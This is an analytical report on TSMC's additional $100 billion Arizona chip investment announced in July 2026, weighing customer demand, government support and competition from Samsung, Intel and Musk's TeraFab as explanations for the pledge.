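# TSMC's extra $100 billion for US chip plants in July 2026, and how far competition explains it

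## What TSMC pledged in July 2026

Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) is the world's largest contract chipmaker. On 16 July 2026 it announced that it would invest another $100 billion in its manufacturing site in Phoenix, Arizona, bringing its US total to $265 billion. This total is a pledge, a publicly announced sum that need not come with a schedule or a contract. TSMC started in Arizona in 2020 with a plan for one plant costing about $12 billion. Some observers attribute the latest addition to competition from other chipmakers, while TSMC's management credits customer demand and government support.

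### What TSMC makes, and for whom

TSMC is a foundry, a company that manufactures chips designed by others, according to SiliconANGLE's *TSMC to increase chip fab investment in Arizona to $40B* (2022). TSMC (2025) named Apple, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom and Qualcomm among its American customers. Phones once dominated the industry's most advanced production, but high-performance computing, which includes processors for AI data centers, brought in 66% of TSMC's revenue in the second quarter of 2026, compared with 22% from smartphones. These figures come from *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), the transcript of the call on which management announced the new pledge.

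A fab is a factory that makes chips on silicon wafers, thin discs that each carry many chips. Fabs differ mainly in their node, the generation of chipmaking technology they run, such as 3-nanometer or 2-nanometer. A smaller number means a newer generation, but the number is a label and does not give the size of anything on the chip. TSMC calls its 4-, 3- and 2-nanometer generations N4, N3 and N2, and the generations after them A16 and A14. GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026) points out that the name A14 does not mean that every feature on the chip measures 1.4 nanometers.

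The leading edge here means the newest nodes in production, 3-nanometer and below. They accounted for a third of TSMC's wafer revenue in the second quarter, with 30% from 3-nanometer chips and 3% from 2-nanometer chips, which TSMC had only begun to produce in quantity. The older 5-nanometer node accounted for another 33%. TSMC's broader "advanced technology" category, which covers 7-nanometer and below, made up 77% of wafer revenue.

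An AI processor usually combines several pieces of silicon, often from different nodes, with stacks of fast memory. After the wafers leave the fab, advanced packaging joins these pieces into one working unit. Packaging plants are separate from fabs and use different equipment, so a country can have a leading-edge fab and still depend on another country to finish the product. Arizona has been in that position, and TSMC began early construction work on its first packaging plant there only in 2026.

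### From $12 billion to $265 billion

The pledge has grown in five steps.

| Date | What TSMC added to the plan | Total pledged |
|---|---|---|
| May 2020 | One fab | About $12 billion |
| December 2022 | A second fab | About $40 billion |
| April 2024 | A third fab | More than $65 billion |
| March 2025 | Three more fabs, two packaging plants and a research center | $165 billion |
| July 2026 | "Four or more" plants, both wafer fabs and packaging plants | $265 billion |

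On 15 May 2020, TSMC (2020) said it intended to build a single 5-nanometer fab with a capacity of 20,000 wafers a month. Construction would start in 2021 and production in 2024, and the company would spend about $12 billion between 2021 and 2029. None of the later announcements gave a period for the spending.

By the end of 2022, TSMC now planned to use the newer N4 process in its first fab and had begun building a second, which would start making 3-nanometer chips in 2026 (TSMC, 2022). Together the fabs would cost about $40 billion and make more than 600,000 wafers a year, or more than 50,000 a month. That was about two and a half times the original capacity for a little over three times the original cost.

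TSMC (2024) announced the third fab on 8 April 2024 and put the total at more than $65 billion. This fab would use 2-nanometer or more advanced technology and start production by the end of the decade. TSMC also added 2-nanometer technology to its plans for the second fab, where production would begin in 2028. The same announcement included preliminary terms for up to $6.6 billion in federal grants under the CHIPS and Science Act, a 2022 law that subsidizes chipmaking in the United States. The U.S. Department of Commerce later finalized the award, with payment tied to construction and production milestones.

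TSMC first added $100 billion eleven months later, on 3 March 2025, when its chief executive, C.C. Wei, appeared at the White House with the new president, Donald Trump. Wei said the money would pay for three more fabs and two packaging plants (Tang and Price, 2025, *TSMC will spend $100 billion to expand chip manufacturing in U.S*). TSMC's release also listed a research and development center. The plan now had six fabs and two packaging plants, for $165 billion.

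The July 2026 pledge was TSMC's second of exactly $100 billion in sixteen months, and it was for a different set of plants. This suggests that TSMC chose a round number for public use rather than adding up construction budgets, though it has not explained how it arrived at either figure.

When TSMC made its July 2026 pledge, most of what it had already promised was still unbuilt or unequipped. The first fab had been producing N4 chips in volume since late 2024. Eight days after the announcement, Chen (2026), in *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles*, reported that equipment would start arriving at the second fab in the fourth quarter of 2026 and at the third in September 2027, and that the site for the fourth was being prepared. TSMC now aims for volume production at the second fab in the second half of 2027. Work on the fifth fab began with a ceremony on 4 December 2026, where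 Trump put TSMC's total pledge at $365 billion. TSMC told Reuters afterwards that the total was still $265 billion, according to Faisal (2026), in *TSMC Breaks Ground on Fifth Arizona Fab*.

### The announcement of 16 July

Wei, by then chairman as well as chief executive, announced the pledge in his prepared remarks on TSMC's quarterly earnings call with financial analysts. The $100 billion would pay for advanced packaging plants and "several more" fabs for logic chips (the kind that compute rather than store data) at 2 nanometers and below. These chips would be more advanced than any TSMC currently makes in Arizona. The money is separate from the 3-nanometer expansion Wei described on the same call, which adds one fab each in Taiwan, Arizona and Japan.

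Wei gave the rest of the terms only when questioned. Sunny Lin, an analyst at the bank UBS, asked how TSMC planned to bring the Arizona capacity into operation. Wei replied that the schedule would depend on the market and that there would probably be "four or more" additional fabs. Lin then asked whether this number covered both wafer production and packaging, and Wei said yes.

Later in the call, Mehdi Hosseini of the brokerage Susquehanna asked again about the timeline, and whether TSMC would spend the $100 billion over three years or five. Wei answered that the company had a plan and was trying to speed it up, but had no firm schedule. He said progress would depend mostly on the market and customer demand. He did not say how TSMC would divide the money between wafer fabs and packaging plants, or which node each fab would run.

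Wei also promised further investment in Taiwan in his prepared remarks. He said TSMC has 13 plants under way there for the coming years, some for leading-edge wafers and some for advanced packaging, so the Arizona plants add to its expansion at home. Still, Arizona will have about 30% of TSMC's capacity at 2-nanometer and beyond once the company completes the fabs it has announced, according to the City of Phoenix's *TSMC Announces Additional $100 Billion Investment In Arizona*.

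### How many plants?

Published counts of the Arizona plants disagree, mostly because people use the word "fab" in two ways. The Commerce Department's release of 16 July, which its standards agency NIST also posted, gives a total of 12 semiconductor and packaging facilities, including four additional ones. That total matches the six fabs and two packaging plants in the plan after March 2025 plus the four additions, excluding the research center.

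Other accounts do not clearly distinguish wafer fabs from packaging plants. The City of Phoenix refers to four more "fabs" at 2-nanometer or better, and then to 12 "facilities". Chan (2026), in *Taiwan’s chip superpower just pledged another $100 billion*, reported that TSMC had already planned six fabrication facilities and would probably build four more fabrication plants. This implies ten wafer fabs in Arizona, which does not fit Wei's answer to Lin. The total also appears elsewhere as "12 fabs". TSMC is partly responsible for the confusion, since Wei himself speaks of "advanced packaging fabs".

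The current plan has fewer than 12 fabs if a fab is a factory that makes chips on wafers. Two of the 12 are the packaging plants from 2025, and some of the four new ones will be packaging plants too. An even split of the four would give Arizona eight wafer fabs and four packaging plants, but TSMC has published no such breakdown, and "or more" allows for a larger number. The distinction matters when comparing TSMC with rival manufacturers because a packaging plant adds nothing to the supply of leading-edge wafers, and a customer can buy wafers from one company and packaging from another.

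### The results behind the pledge

TSMC announced the investment during an exceptionally strong year. Second-quarter revenue was $40.2 billion, 12% more than in the first quarter. The gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of production, was 67.7%. Chan reported that net profit rose 77% from a year earlier to a record of about $22 billion. Management raised its forecast for 2026 revenue growth in US dollars from over 30% to slightly above 40%.

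TSMC also raised its 2026 guidance for capital expenditure (capex), or spending on plants and equipment, from $52–56 billion to $60–64 billion. Between 70% and 80% of this would go to advanced process technologies, about 10% to specialty ones, and the remaining 10% to 20% to packaging, testing and making masks, the stencils that carry a chip's pattern. Wendell Huang, the chief financial officer, declined to give a figure for later years but said that capex over the next three years would exceed that of the past three by a wider margin than the company had previously indicated.

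At the midpoint of the new capex guidance range, $100 billion is about nineteen months of TSMC's worldwide capex, and the full $265 billion is a little more than four years' worth. The company held $110 billion in cash and marketable securities at the end of June, so it can afford to build. But the guidance does not show how fast it will build in Arizona, because TSMC divides the budget by type of technology, not by country.

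Strong results also don't explain the location. A manufacturer with more orders than it can fill has good reason to add plants, but TSMC's plants outside Taiwan lower its gross margin. TSMC may have chosen Arizona anyway because of competitive pressure, the risk of losing orders to a rival manufacturer such as Samsung or Intel if it does not act. It may also face customer pressure, with buyers asking for more capacity or for capacity in a particular country. Governments can apply policy pressure by using tariffs, subsidies, trade terms and official requests to reward or penalize the choice of location.

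These can be hard to tell apart in practice. Suppose an American chip designer, worried about tariffs on imported chips, asks TSMC for wafers made in Arizona and mentions that it has been talking to Intel. Tariff policy prompted the request, and the possibility of losing the order to Intel gives TSMC more reason to agree. If TSMC then builds the fab, its management can truthfully say that it did so because a customer asked. Judging how much competition contributed means asking whether TSMC would have pledged as much for Arizona if its customers had had no other supplier.

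## What TSMC's managers said about competition

No TSMC manager has been quoted saying that competition caused the July pledge. When asked about the investment, managers mostly credited demand from American customers and support from governments. Wei said that TSMC considers competition whenever it thinks about business, and Huang, the chief financial officer, said that it does not want to leave any business for others. Neither was speaking specifically about Arizona. Bloomberg's interview with Huang comes closest to naming competition as a cause. It gives fending off rivals as one purpose of the $100 billion, but only in paraphrase.

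### Wei's explanation on the earnings call

In his prepared remarks on 16 July, Wei credited "strong collaboration and support from our leading US customers" and from the US federal, state and city governments. He said the new plants would serve those customers' demand over several years, strengthen the American supply chain and support well-paid jobs. He did not mention any rival. His closest reference to competition was the phrase "competitive position", which he used about TSMC in a passage on weak demand for consumer products.

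Wei gave a more direct explanation in reply to Sunny Lin of UBS. Lin had called the investment "pretty important for you to secure the business in the US", which could refer to rivals, to tariffs or to both. Wei did not take up the remark. He said that the trend was so strong that TSMC had announced the additional $100 billion. (TSMC's transcript has "makeup trend", apparently a mishearing of "megatrend", his usual word for the growth of AI.)

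A company would probably give these reasons in public whatever its motives were. Customers and governments like credit, and if a market leader said its rivals had forced it to build, it would be telling investors that its orders were at risk. Wei's silence about competition is therefore only weak evidence that competition played no part.

### The question about Samsung and Intel

Charlie Chan of Morgan Stanley asked how TSMC would deal with rival foundries. He set aside TeraFab, Elon Musk's project to make chips in Texas, because he accepted that there was "no shortcut" for a newcomer. He was more concerned about Samsung, which was making large profits from memory chips, and Intel, which US policy supported. He said several American companies were already talking to them.

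Wei joked that he was jealous of Samsung's money. He said that TSMC, like Intel, had government support, "although we don't announce it". But TSMC had announced preliminary terms for its CHIPS Act grants in 2024, and Wei did not explain what other support he meant. He then argued that money and government help matter less than technology, manufacturing and customer trust.

Wei said a chip designer needs about five years to move to a new foundry. The designer has to learn the foundry's technology, try it out on test chips, and then work with the foundry to prepare capacity and raise production. Borrowing a customer's comparison, Wei said choosing a foundry is not like buying milk from 7-Eleven, because a shopper who dislikes the milk in one store can go to another.

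Taken at face value, Wei's answer weakens the case that competition caused the pledge. If changing foundries takes five years, TSMC has little reason to fear losing many orders soon. But the same delay means chip designers are already choosing their suppliers for the early 2030s. TSMC has no firm schedule for the new Arizona plants, and some of them could well open around then. A foundry worried about those later orders would have good reason to promise capacity now. Wei didn't make this argument or mention Arizona in his answer, but his five-year estimate is compatible with it.

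Chan also asked about ASML, the Dutch company whose extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines print the finest patterns on leading-edge chips. He said ASML had just announced that it would expand its EUV capacity for 2028, and asked whether TSMC worried that its competitors would take more of the machines and build large capacity of their own. Jeff Su, the head of investor relations, restated each question before management answered it. This time he passed on only the part about Samsung and Intel, and Wei did not discuss the machines. Chan ended by saying he hoped TSMC could buy more milk "so other people cannot get it", which may have been an allusion to the machines. No other analyst on the call came as close to asking whether TSMC buys equipment partly to keep it from rivals, and the managers did not address the point.

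### Whether competition is "number one"

Gokul Hariharan of JPMorgan asked whether TSMC considers competitive pressure when it decides how much capacity to add, as well as listening to its customers and their customers. He suggested that a long shortage is not really desirable for a market leader. Wei agreed: "every time when we think about business, we consider the competition. That's number one."

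The rest of Wei's answer suggests that he was listing steps, although on its own this remark sounds as if he ranked competition above everything else. He continued with "and then we look at where we are", and after another "and then" he came to TSMC's assessment of demand. He called these "typical things" in the company's daily life. Counting aloud was also common on the call. Hariharan had just ended the first part of his question with "That's one", and Su often numbered the parts of a question as he restated them.

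Wei probably used "number one" to introduce competition as the first item in a list, not to rank it as the most important. He spent most of the remaining answer on how TSMC collects and checks its customers' forecasts. He does sometimes use the phrase for a ranking. Shortly before, he had told Arthur Lai of Macquarie, "Our number one is to support our customers' success." But if he meant a ranking both times, TSMC would have two top priorities.

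He had also described capacity planning in his prepared remarks, before anyone asked about rivals. He mentioned customers' product plans, the long lead time for new technology, and assessments of market demand "from both a top-down and bottom-up approach", but not competition.

Wei ranked his reasons explicitly only when Felix Pan of KGI Securities asked why TSMC had raised its 2026 capex guidance. He said the most important reason was that demand kept increasing and TSMC felt "pressure from the customer" to expand. He started to say that customers "drive" TSMC, then corrected himself and said they "cooperate" with it. His second reason was rising equipment prices. Customers can press harder when they have another supplier to turn to, but Wei did not say that any had threatened to leave.

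Pan asked about the worldwide budget and Hariharan about capacity in general. Wei's reply to Hariharan is good evidence that TSMC considers competition in all its planning, presumably including its plans for Arizona. But it doesn't show how much competition affected those plans, or whether TSMC would have pledged less without it.

### Rival packaging plants

Wei was much more relaxed about competition in advanced packaging. When Lai asked about EMIB-T, an Intel packaging technology that was gaining customers, Wei said he welcomed an alternative because TSMC's packaging capacity was so tight that it was limiting his customers' growth. If another company packages a chip, TSMC can still sell the wafer, and wafers are most of its business.

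Haas Liu of Bank of America asked whether growing competition in packaging could reduce the value of TSMC's foundry business. Su rephrased the question as whether success in packaging could help a rival win wafer orders. Wei replied that the two businesses were "two different things". If they were the same, he said, the packaging specialist ASE would have become TSMC's competitor in wafers too.

The $100 billion will pay for packaging plants as well as wafer fabs, and competition with rivals is a weaker explanation for the packaging plants. If Wei was glad to see Intel take some packaging orders, he can hardly have been trying to keep every order from Intel. A shortage of packaging is a simpler reason to build those plants. Defending against rivals remains a plausible motive for the wafer fabs, because TSMC loses any wafer order that goes to Intel or Samsung.

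Welcoming a competitor is also easy when there are more orders than the industry can fill. Wei's attitude might change once TSMC has spare packaging capacity, and the Arizona plants would still exist then.

### Huang's interviews after the call

Huang gave interviews to Bloomberg, CNBC and Reuters in the days after the call, and he was blunter about rivals than Wei had been. In his best-known remark, he told CNBC that TSMC saw strong demand over several years and that "we do not plan to leave any food on the table for anybody else" (ChinaTechNews, *TSMC is accelerating Arizona fab buildout to capitalize on AI demand*, 2026).

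The food in Huang's metaphor is business that TSMC could win, and "anybody else" must mean other chipmakers, so he was saying that TSMC wants to fill orders that might otherwise go to a rival. But he did not give this as the reason for the Arizona pledge. According to the same article, he attributed the new investment to robust US customer demand and strong government support.

News coverage presented the two statements closer together. *TSMC's $265B U.S. Bet* (2026), by the market research firm TrendForce, used the food remark in its headline, directly after the Arizona total. The article opened with a report that Intel planned to make most of the compute tiles for one of its own processors in-house. A reader could easily conclude that Huang had described the $265 billion as an answer to Intel, but he did not do so in the words TrendForce quoted.

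Huang made his plainest statement about rivals in the Reuters interview. Lee and Blanchard (2026), in *TSMC expects ‘strong, multi-year’ demand for AI chips*, noted that Samsung and Intel were trying to narrow TSMC's lead. Huang replied that TSMC did not mean to "leave anything on the table". He called its rivals good but said TSMC was "even better".

Huang gave Reuters a different reason for the pledge. TSMC was "very happy" with its progress in Arizona, and Lee and Blanchard reported that this was why it had decided to increase the investment to $265 billion. Yields (the share of chips that work) at the first Arizona fab were "as good as" those at TSMC's main fab in Taiwan. Huang also cited customer demand and said TSMC was very grateful for US government support.

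Good progress in Arizona makes further investment there less risky, but it does not explain why TSMC needs more plants. Huang mentioned that land is scarce in Taiwan, which is a possible reason unrelated to rivals. TSMC uses whatever land it can get there for its newest technologies, because its researchers and production staff have to work closely together when a new process starts up. Once the process is stable, TSMC can consider transferring it overseas. Huang did not say that the land shortage led to the July pledge.

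Bloomberg interviewed Huang on Friday 17 July. According to an account on the Chinese news site Phoenix, 凤凰网科技's *台积电CFO回应马斯克、英特尔竞争* (2026), Huang said that TSMC would invest the additional $100 billion to meet strong demand from US customers and to fend off ambitious rivals. A second Chinese report, 金融界's *台积电CFO黄仁昭回应三星电子、英特尔等竞争* (2026), has almost the same sentence but attributes it to "a TSMC executive". The two reports agree so closely that the sentence probably comes from Bloomberg's own article.

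But neither report puts the sentence in quotation marks. Huang may have named both purposes himself, or Bloomberg's reporters may have combined his explanation of the pledge with his separate remarks about rivals. Even if the paraphrase is accurate, it lists competition as the second of two reasons, after customer demand, and does not show how much either mattered.

The words 凤凰网科技 does quote are closer to what Huang told CNBC and Reuters. He said TSMC was doing everything it could to expand capacity and support its customers' growth, and that it also wanted to make clear to the outside world that it would not hand any market opportunity to others. This last remark suggests another use for a large public pledge, since customers who hear that more capacity is coming may be less inclined to spend years preparing to use another foundry. Huang did not say TSMC had announced the $100 billion for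 this purpose, but a round figure without a schedule could serve it.

According to 凤凰网科技, Musk said that TSMC's lack of capacity was one reason he was starting to make chips himself. His project shows why TSMC might worry about unmet orders. Customers it can't supply would have to wait if it had no potential rivals, but when they can go to another foundry or build their own fab, TSMC can lose their business permanently.

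This gives TSMC a competitive reason to expand, but Huang's remarks about rivals do not explain why it chose Arizona. New plants in Taiwan could fill the same orders, and CNBC put the cost of building a fab in the US at four to five times the cost in Taiwan.

### How the explanations changed from March 2025

TSMC first added $100 billion to its Arizona plans in March 2025. Both the company and Taiwan's president, Lai Ching-te, attributed the investment to customer demand and not to political pressure from the Trump administration, according to *$100 billion Arizona chips project will break dependence on China* (Bodeen, 2025), an Associated Press report on Lai's meeting later that month with Arizona's governor, Katie Hobbs.

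By June 2026 Wei was willing to give the US government some of the credit for TSMC's American investment. On 4 June, the day of TSMC's annual shareholders' meeting, he hinted that the company might increase that investment again. 中央社's *台積電再加碼投資美國？* (2026), a report by Taiwan's Central News Agency, says he cited his customers' frightening growth in recent years and the US government's continued encouragement to invest. He said TSMC would discuss any new plan with Taiwan's government and announce it only after approval. He made the July pledge six weeks later, so he may already have had it in mind.

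This was a change of emphasis, but it did not contradict the earlier denial, since a company can welcome encouragement and still say that nobody forced it to act. In a BBC interview that same month, Huang also denied that geopolitical pressure was behind TSMC's expansion abroad (권, 2026, *TSMC "인플레로 비용 상승…반도체 가격 인상 가능성 배제 안해"*). In July, Wei again thanked American governments for their support. The Commerce Department went further in a release posted by NIST, crediting the trade and investment deal that the United States and Taiwan had announced in January.

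Competition was not among the reasons TSMC gave in March 2025 or June 2026 for investing more in America, although Wei discussed both rivals and further American investment on the same day in June. In response to shareholders' concerns about competition, he said TSMC would strive to keep winning against Intel and Samsung, according to the Central News Agency's *TSMC Chairman Wei* (2026). At a news conference after the shareholder meeting, he said of the shortage, "We are trying not to become the bottleneck" (Wang, *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply*, 2026). He also dismissed concerns that South Korea would take over from Taiwan in the AI supply chain.

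Wei had sounded less confident on the first-quarter earnings call in April 2026, when he described Intel as a "formidable competitor" that should not be underestimated, according to EMSNow's *TSMC on Terafab*. He also pointed out that Intel and Tesla, Musk's car company, were both still TSMC customers. By then, the two companies were working together on the TeraFab project, a plant that could take orders away from TSMC.

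In April, Wei responded to TeraFab by saying that there are no shortcuts in the foundry business, and in June he gave Musk his blessing. But on 15 October, he said TSMC was evaluating whether to collaborate with TeraFab in Texas, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC evaluating Texas production, cooperation with Terafab* (2026).

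## The rivals: Samsung, Intel and TeraFab

Samsung could take American orders from TSMC soonest, because it plans to make 2-nanometer chips in volume in Texas in 2027. Intel already runs a comparable process in Arizona, but mostly for its own products, and it did not announce its first outside customer for that process until November 2026. TeraFab, Musk's project, has not made a chip yet and would supply only his own companies.

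Samsung and Intel start far behind TSMC. In the third quarter of 2025, TSMC had about 71% of worldwide foundry revenue and Samsung about 7%, according to TrendForce. Intel was not in TrendForce's top ten, because its plants mostly make Intel's own chips. But these shares cover old and new nodes in every country, so they are a poor guide to who can win a customer that wants leading-edge wafers made in America. TSMC is weaker in that market, because its only working fab in Arizona makes N4 chips and it does not expect to make anything newer there in volume until the second half of 2027.

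### Samsung's plant in Texas

Samsung is building its American leading-edge site in Taylor, near Austin. It plans to start operating the first fab by the end of 2026 and reach full-scale production in early 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Samsung Sets Taylor Fab 1 Start by End of 2026*.

Reports disagree about whether production has begun. In August, Electrek's *Tesla, SpaceX confirm ‘Terafab’ chip fab site* (2026) described Samsung's Texas fab as "in production" on AI5, Tesla's next chip for self-driving cars and robots. In September, Farooqui (2026), in *Push to make Tesla chips sees Samsung's Texas fab begin production early*, also reported that production had started. But Free Press Journal's *Samsung's Texas Chip Plant To Begin Trial Operations In December* put the start of even trial operations in December. On 3 December, 张 (2026), in *400亿美元大单！马斯克旗下Terafab考虑向ASML采购光刻机*, still described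 AI5 as in trial production at Taylor. Most likely, Samsung has been running small batches of AI5 wafers to test the chip and the process, which some reporters call production while others reserve the term for volume manufacturing.

AI5 is also the clearest case of Samsung taking American work from TSMC. In July 2025 Musk said that TSMC would make the chip, first in Taiwan and then in Arizona. By October he had decided to split production between TSMC and Samsung. This gave Tesla a second source, meaning another manufacturer for the same kind of product, but it required extra design work because each foundry needs its own version of the chip. *Samsung Taylor fab enters production phase for Tesla's AI5 chip* (Nam, 2026) reports that a Samsung engineer announced on LinkedIn in July 2026 that Samsung's version was ready for manufacture, then deleted the post.

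Tesla could move quickly because Samsung already made its earlier chips, so Tesla's move doesn't refute Wei's estimate that a chip designer needs about five years to change foundries. A company that has only used TSMC would have more to learn.

Samsung's larger contract with Tesla is for AI6, the generation after AI5. It is worth $16.5 billion and runs through 2033. That sum is less than half of TSMC's revenue in the second quarter of 2026 alone, although Musk has said Tesla will probably buy much more than this minimum.

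The contract is also too small to pay for the plant. Samsung is investing more than $17 billion in Taylor and will write off the equipment over five years, which EconoTimes expects to reduce early earnings. If three quarters of the money goes on equipment, the write-off comes to about $2.5 billion a year. The AI6 contract would bring in about $2.4 billion a year if Samsung delivered evenly from 2027 to 2033, and Samsung must also pay for staff, power and materials out of that. So Samsung needs more customers and has good reason to offer them low prices.

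Samsung can afford to do this because it also makes memory chips, which the AI boom has made extremely profitable. Wei told analysts on the July call that he was jealous of a memory company's 86% gross margin, compared with TSMC's 67.7%. He did not name the company, and Samsung's margin may be different. Still, few foundries have another business that could fund a half-empty fab for years.

Samsung's chances of winning more customers will depend largely on yield. Liang (2026) argues in *Samsung's US 2nm ramp faces no room for error* that Samsung must show competitive yields and steady output at Taylor before it can turn large orders into a wider recovery. Liang names Broadcom as a possible 2-nanometer customer, though as of October its orders were only potential. Broadcom designs AI processors for other companies and is one of TSMC's main American customers, so losing its orders to Samsung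 would hurt TSMC more than losing Tesla's.

Foundries rarely publish their yields, so outsiders will probably judge Taylor's progress by which customers sign up. The timing of Tesla's AI5 chip is another risk for Samsung. 张 reports that Tesla may be unable to mass-produce the chip in 2027, partly because a design partner gave its limited TSMC capacity to other customers. A delay could leave Taylor short of work in its first year.

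Samsung is preparing to expand anyway. The mayor of Taylor said in August that the foundations for a second fab were largely done (Farooqui, 2026, *Samsung racing ahead to complete work on its second Texas chip factory*). TSMC's first Arizona fab took more than three years to go from the start of construction to volume production. At that pace, Samsung's second fab would open around 2029 or 2030.

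### Intel's 18A and 14A nodes

Intel names its nodes in angstroms, or tenths of a nanometer, so its 18A is roughly the same generation as the 2-nanometer nodes of TSMC and Samsung. It makes 18A chips in Chandler, Arizona, in the same metropolitan area as TSMC's site. Intel is the only one of the three foundries already making chips of this generation in volume in the United States, but it has lacked customers.

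On 18 November 2026 Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, told a conference in Austin that "we just signed the first customer" for 18A. *Intel signs first outside customer for its 18A chip process* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the customer will use 18A-P, an improved version. Intel began risk production of 18A-P, the trial stage before mass production, in June. It has not disclosed the customer's name, the order size or the date of mass production. *인텔, 18A-P 첫 외부 고객 확보…파운드리 재건 신호탄?* (박, 2026) concludes that nobody can yet judge how much revenue the deal will bring.

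Tan presumably used "first" to mean the first firm commitment to production, since Microsoft had said in February 2024 that it planned to have a chip made on 18A, and Intel had announced a similar plan with Amazon that September. If so, Microsoft and Amazon went two years without making such a commitment after announcing their plans, which is a reason to treat reports of interest in Intel cautiously.

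The analyst Ben Bajarin nevertheless called the signing a huge win. He guessed that the customer was Nvidia, Apple or one of the big cloud companies, which he said were struggling to get enough TSMC capacity for their processors (凤凰网's *英特尔代工业务迎来关键里程碑！陈立武：18A芯片工艺签下首家外部客户* (2026)). If he is right, TSMC has already lost an order from a customer it wants to keep.

More companies are looking at 14A, Intel's next node. Eight appear in the headline of a September TechSpot report, *Amazon, Apple, AMD, Google, Tesla, Microsoft, Nvidia, and Qualcomm are all reportedly*. Apple, AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm are four of the five American customers that TSMC named in 2025. Evaluating a process commits a company to very little, and a chip designer may do it just to get a better price from TSMC. 14A would also have to compete with TSMC's A14, which Wei says will enter volume production in 2028, so Intel needs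 to persuade these companies fairly soon.

In July 2025 Intel warned investors that it might pause or abandon its 14A manufacturing process if it could not win a significant outside customer. Musk eased this worry in April 2026, when he said that Tesla planned to use 14A for TeraFab's chips, according to TrendForce's *Intel Tapped as Tesla Wins First 14A Customer Spot in Terafab Push*. TeraFab has since obtained a license to the process. The license brings Intel money and credibility, but it does not fill Intel's fabs, because Musk's plant would make the wafers.

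Intel may not have trouble filling its fabs for now. In June, James (2026) wrote in *Intel's fab roadmap examined* that Intel had cancelled fabs in three countries and then run out of capacity. Wafers for outside customers take up capacity that Intel also needs for its own processors. Until it builds more, this limits how much business it can take from TSMC, however good 18A turns out to be.

### The return of Nova Lake

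Intel's Nova Lake processors are an example of the competition for manufacturing capacity. Intel had planned to have many of their compute tiles, the pieces of silicon that do the calculating, made on TSMC's 2-nanometer node. TrendForce reports that Intel now plans to make 80–90% of the tiles itself on its 18A node.

This takes an order from TSMC, but TSMC can probably replace it easily. Taiwan's Commercial Times, cited by TrendForce, reports that the freed capacity could go to other leading-edge customers and that AMD is likely to benefit. AMD's next server processor, Venice, uses the same TSMC node and competes directly with Intel's. TSMC currently makes its 2-nanometer chips in Taiwan, so the loss has no immediate effect on its Arizona plants.

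Intel's decision to move its own product to 18A suggests to customers that it trusts the process. Reported yields support this. TrendForce, citing the website Wccftech, says they rose from 65% to as much as 85% within a quarter.

An outside customer would want to know how large the chips were, because a larger chip is more likely to contain a defect. Eight square centimeters is about the largest an AI processor can be in one piece. If 85% of one-square-centimeter chips work and defects fall at random across the wafer, only about 27% of chips that size would work, because all eight squares must work (0.85 to the eighth power). Designers can raise this yield by adding spare circuits and selling chips with some parts switched off. Even so, a good yield on small tiles does not prove that Intel could make large AI processors cheaply.

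### What the US government's stake changes

The US government is one of Intel's largest shareholders. In August 2025 it agreed to pay $8.9 billion for 433 million new shares, or just under 10% of the company. Most of this was money the government had already awarded Intel, but not yet paid, as grants under the CHIPS Act and a defense program called Secure Enclave.

The government took no seat on the board and agreed to vote with the board in most cases. It also received warrants to buy a further 5% of Intel at a fixed price, which it can use only if Intel stops owning at least 51% of its foundry business. The warrants make it more expensive for Intel to sell the foundry. That is reassuring for a chip designer choosing a supplier for the next ten years, because Intel has less reason to leave the business if it struggles again.

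None of these terms requires anyone to buy wafers from Intel. The more important change may be that the government now profits when an American company moves an order from TSMC to Intel. It also sets tariffs and negotiates with the companies that would place those orders. The same government supports TSMC with grants and tax credits but owns no shares in it. Intel's policy support, which Chan raised on the July call, was a reasonable worry for a TSMC investor, though no public evidence shows that Intel has yet won an order because of the government's shareholding.

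### TeraFab

TeraFab is a joint project of Tesla and SpaceX, which now includes Musk's AI company, xAI. Musk announced it in March 2026 with a headline cost of $25 billion. In August the two companies chose a site in Grimes County, northwest of Houston, and put the first phase at $16.8 billion. Texas added a $30 million grant, according to the Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Announces SpaceX Expansion In Grimes County* (2026). The companies plan to make, package and test logic and memory chips in a 100-million-square-foot complex.

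TeraFab's aims are far larger than its $16.8 billion budget. It has told equipment suppliers that it wants to process a million wafers a month by 2032, including 300,000 for logic chips, according to 张, who cites the Japanese newspaper Nikkei. In 2022, TSMC planned to spend $40 billion on its first two Arizona fabs, which would process about 50,000 wafers a month. At that rate, $16.8 billion would buy capacity for about 21,000 wafers a month, or 7% of TeraFab's logic target, and leave nothing for memory and packaging.

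The partners' commitment was also loose. In its May IPO filing, SpaceX described TeraFab as a "general framework". Electrek notes that neither company had made a binding commitment or was obliged to stay in the project. Tesla and SpaceX are now negotiating a merger, which would put the project under one owner and remove this uncertainty.

Tesla broke ground on a small research fab near Austin in April. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, expects the building to take 15 months and the equipment another six, according to Tom's Hardware's *Terafab will reportedly receive its first ASML EUV tool in mid-2027*. On that schedule, the first experimental wafers would come in early 2028, although Musk wants trial production by the middle of 2027.

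Musk's target for volume production at the main site is the third or fourth quarter of 2028. He called it highly aspirational and gave it "big error bars", according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk says ASML and other critical semiconductor equipment suppliers will expedite*. To meet it, a new company would have to build faster than TSMC did in Arizona, even though TSMC had decades of experience and a process it already ran in Taiwan. The new company would also use a node that Intel itself has not yet brought to volume production.

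*馬斯克造晶片卡關 關鍵設備傳延到明年* (范, 2026), citing The Information, reports that about 300 people from the two companies work on TeraFab in Austin, including a former manager of an Intel fab, and that Intel's staff advise on equipment. TSMC has also discussed licensing a process to TeraFab, but people involved in the talks thought a deal unlikely because TSMC might insist on leading the project and Musk would probably refuse.

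Even if everything worked, TeraFab could take only some of TSMC's orders. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's massive Terafab chip-making facility starts to take shape* describes a fab that would serve only Musk's companies, making chips for Tesla's cars and robots and for the data centers SpaceX wants to put in space. Apple and AMD could not move their orders there. TSMC could lose its share of Tesla's chips and perhaps some orders for the Nvidia processors that Musk's companies buy in very large numbers, though Nvidia would probably have other buyers for those.

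In the meantime, TeraFab may send business to TSMC's other rivals. Tesla has talked to Intel about making Tesla's AI chips if its own fab is late. The longer TeraFab takes, the more Musk may need Intel and Samsung.

### Packaging: EMIB-T and CoWoS

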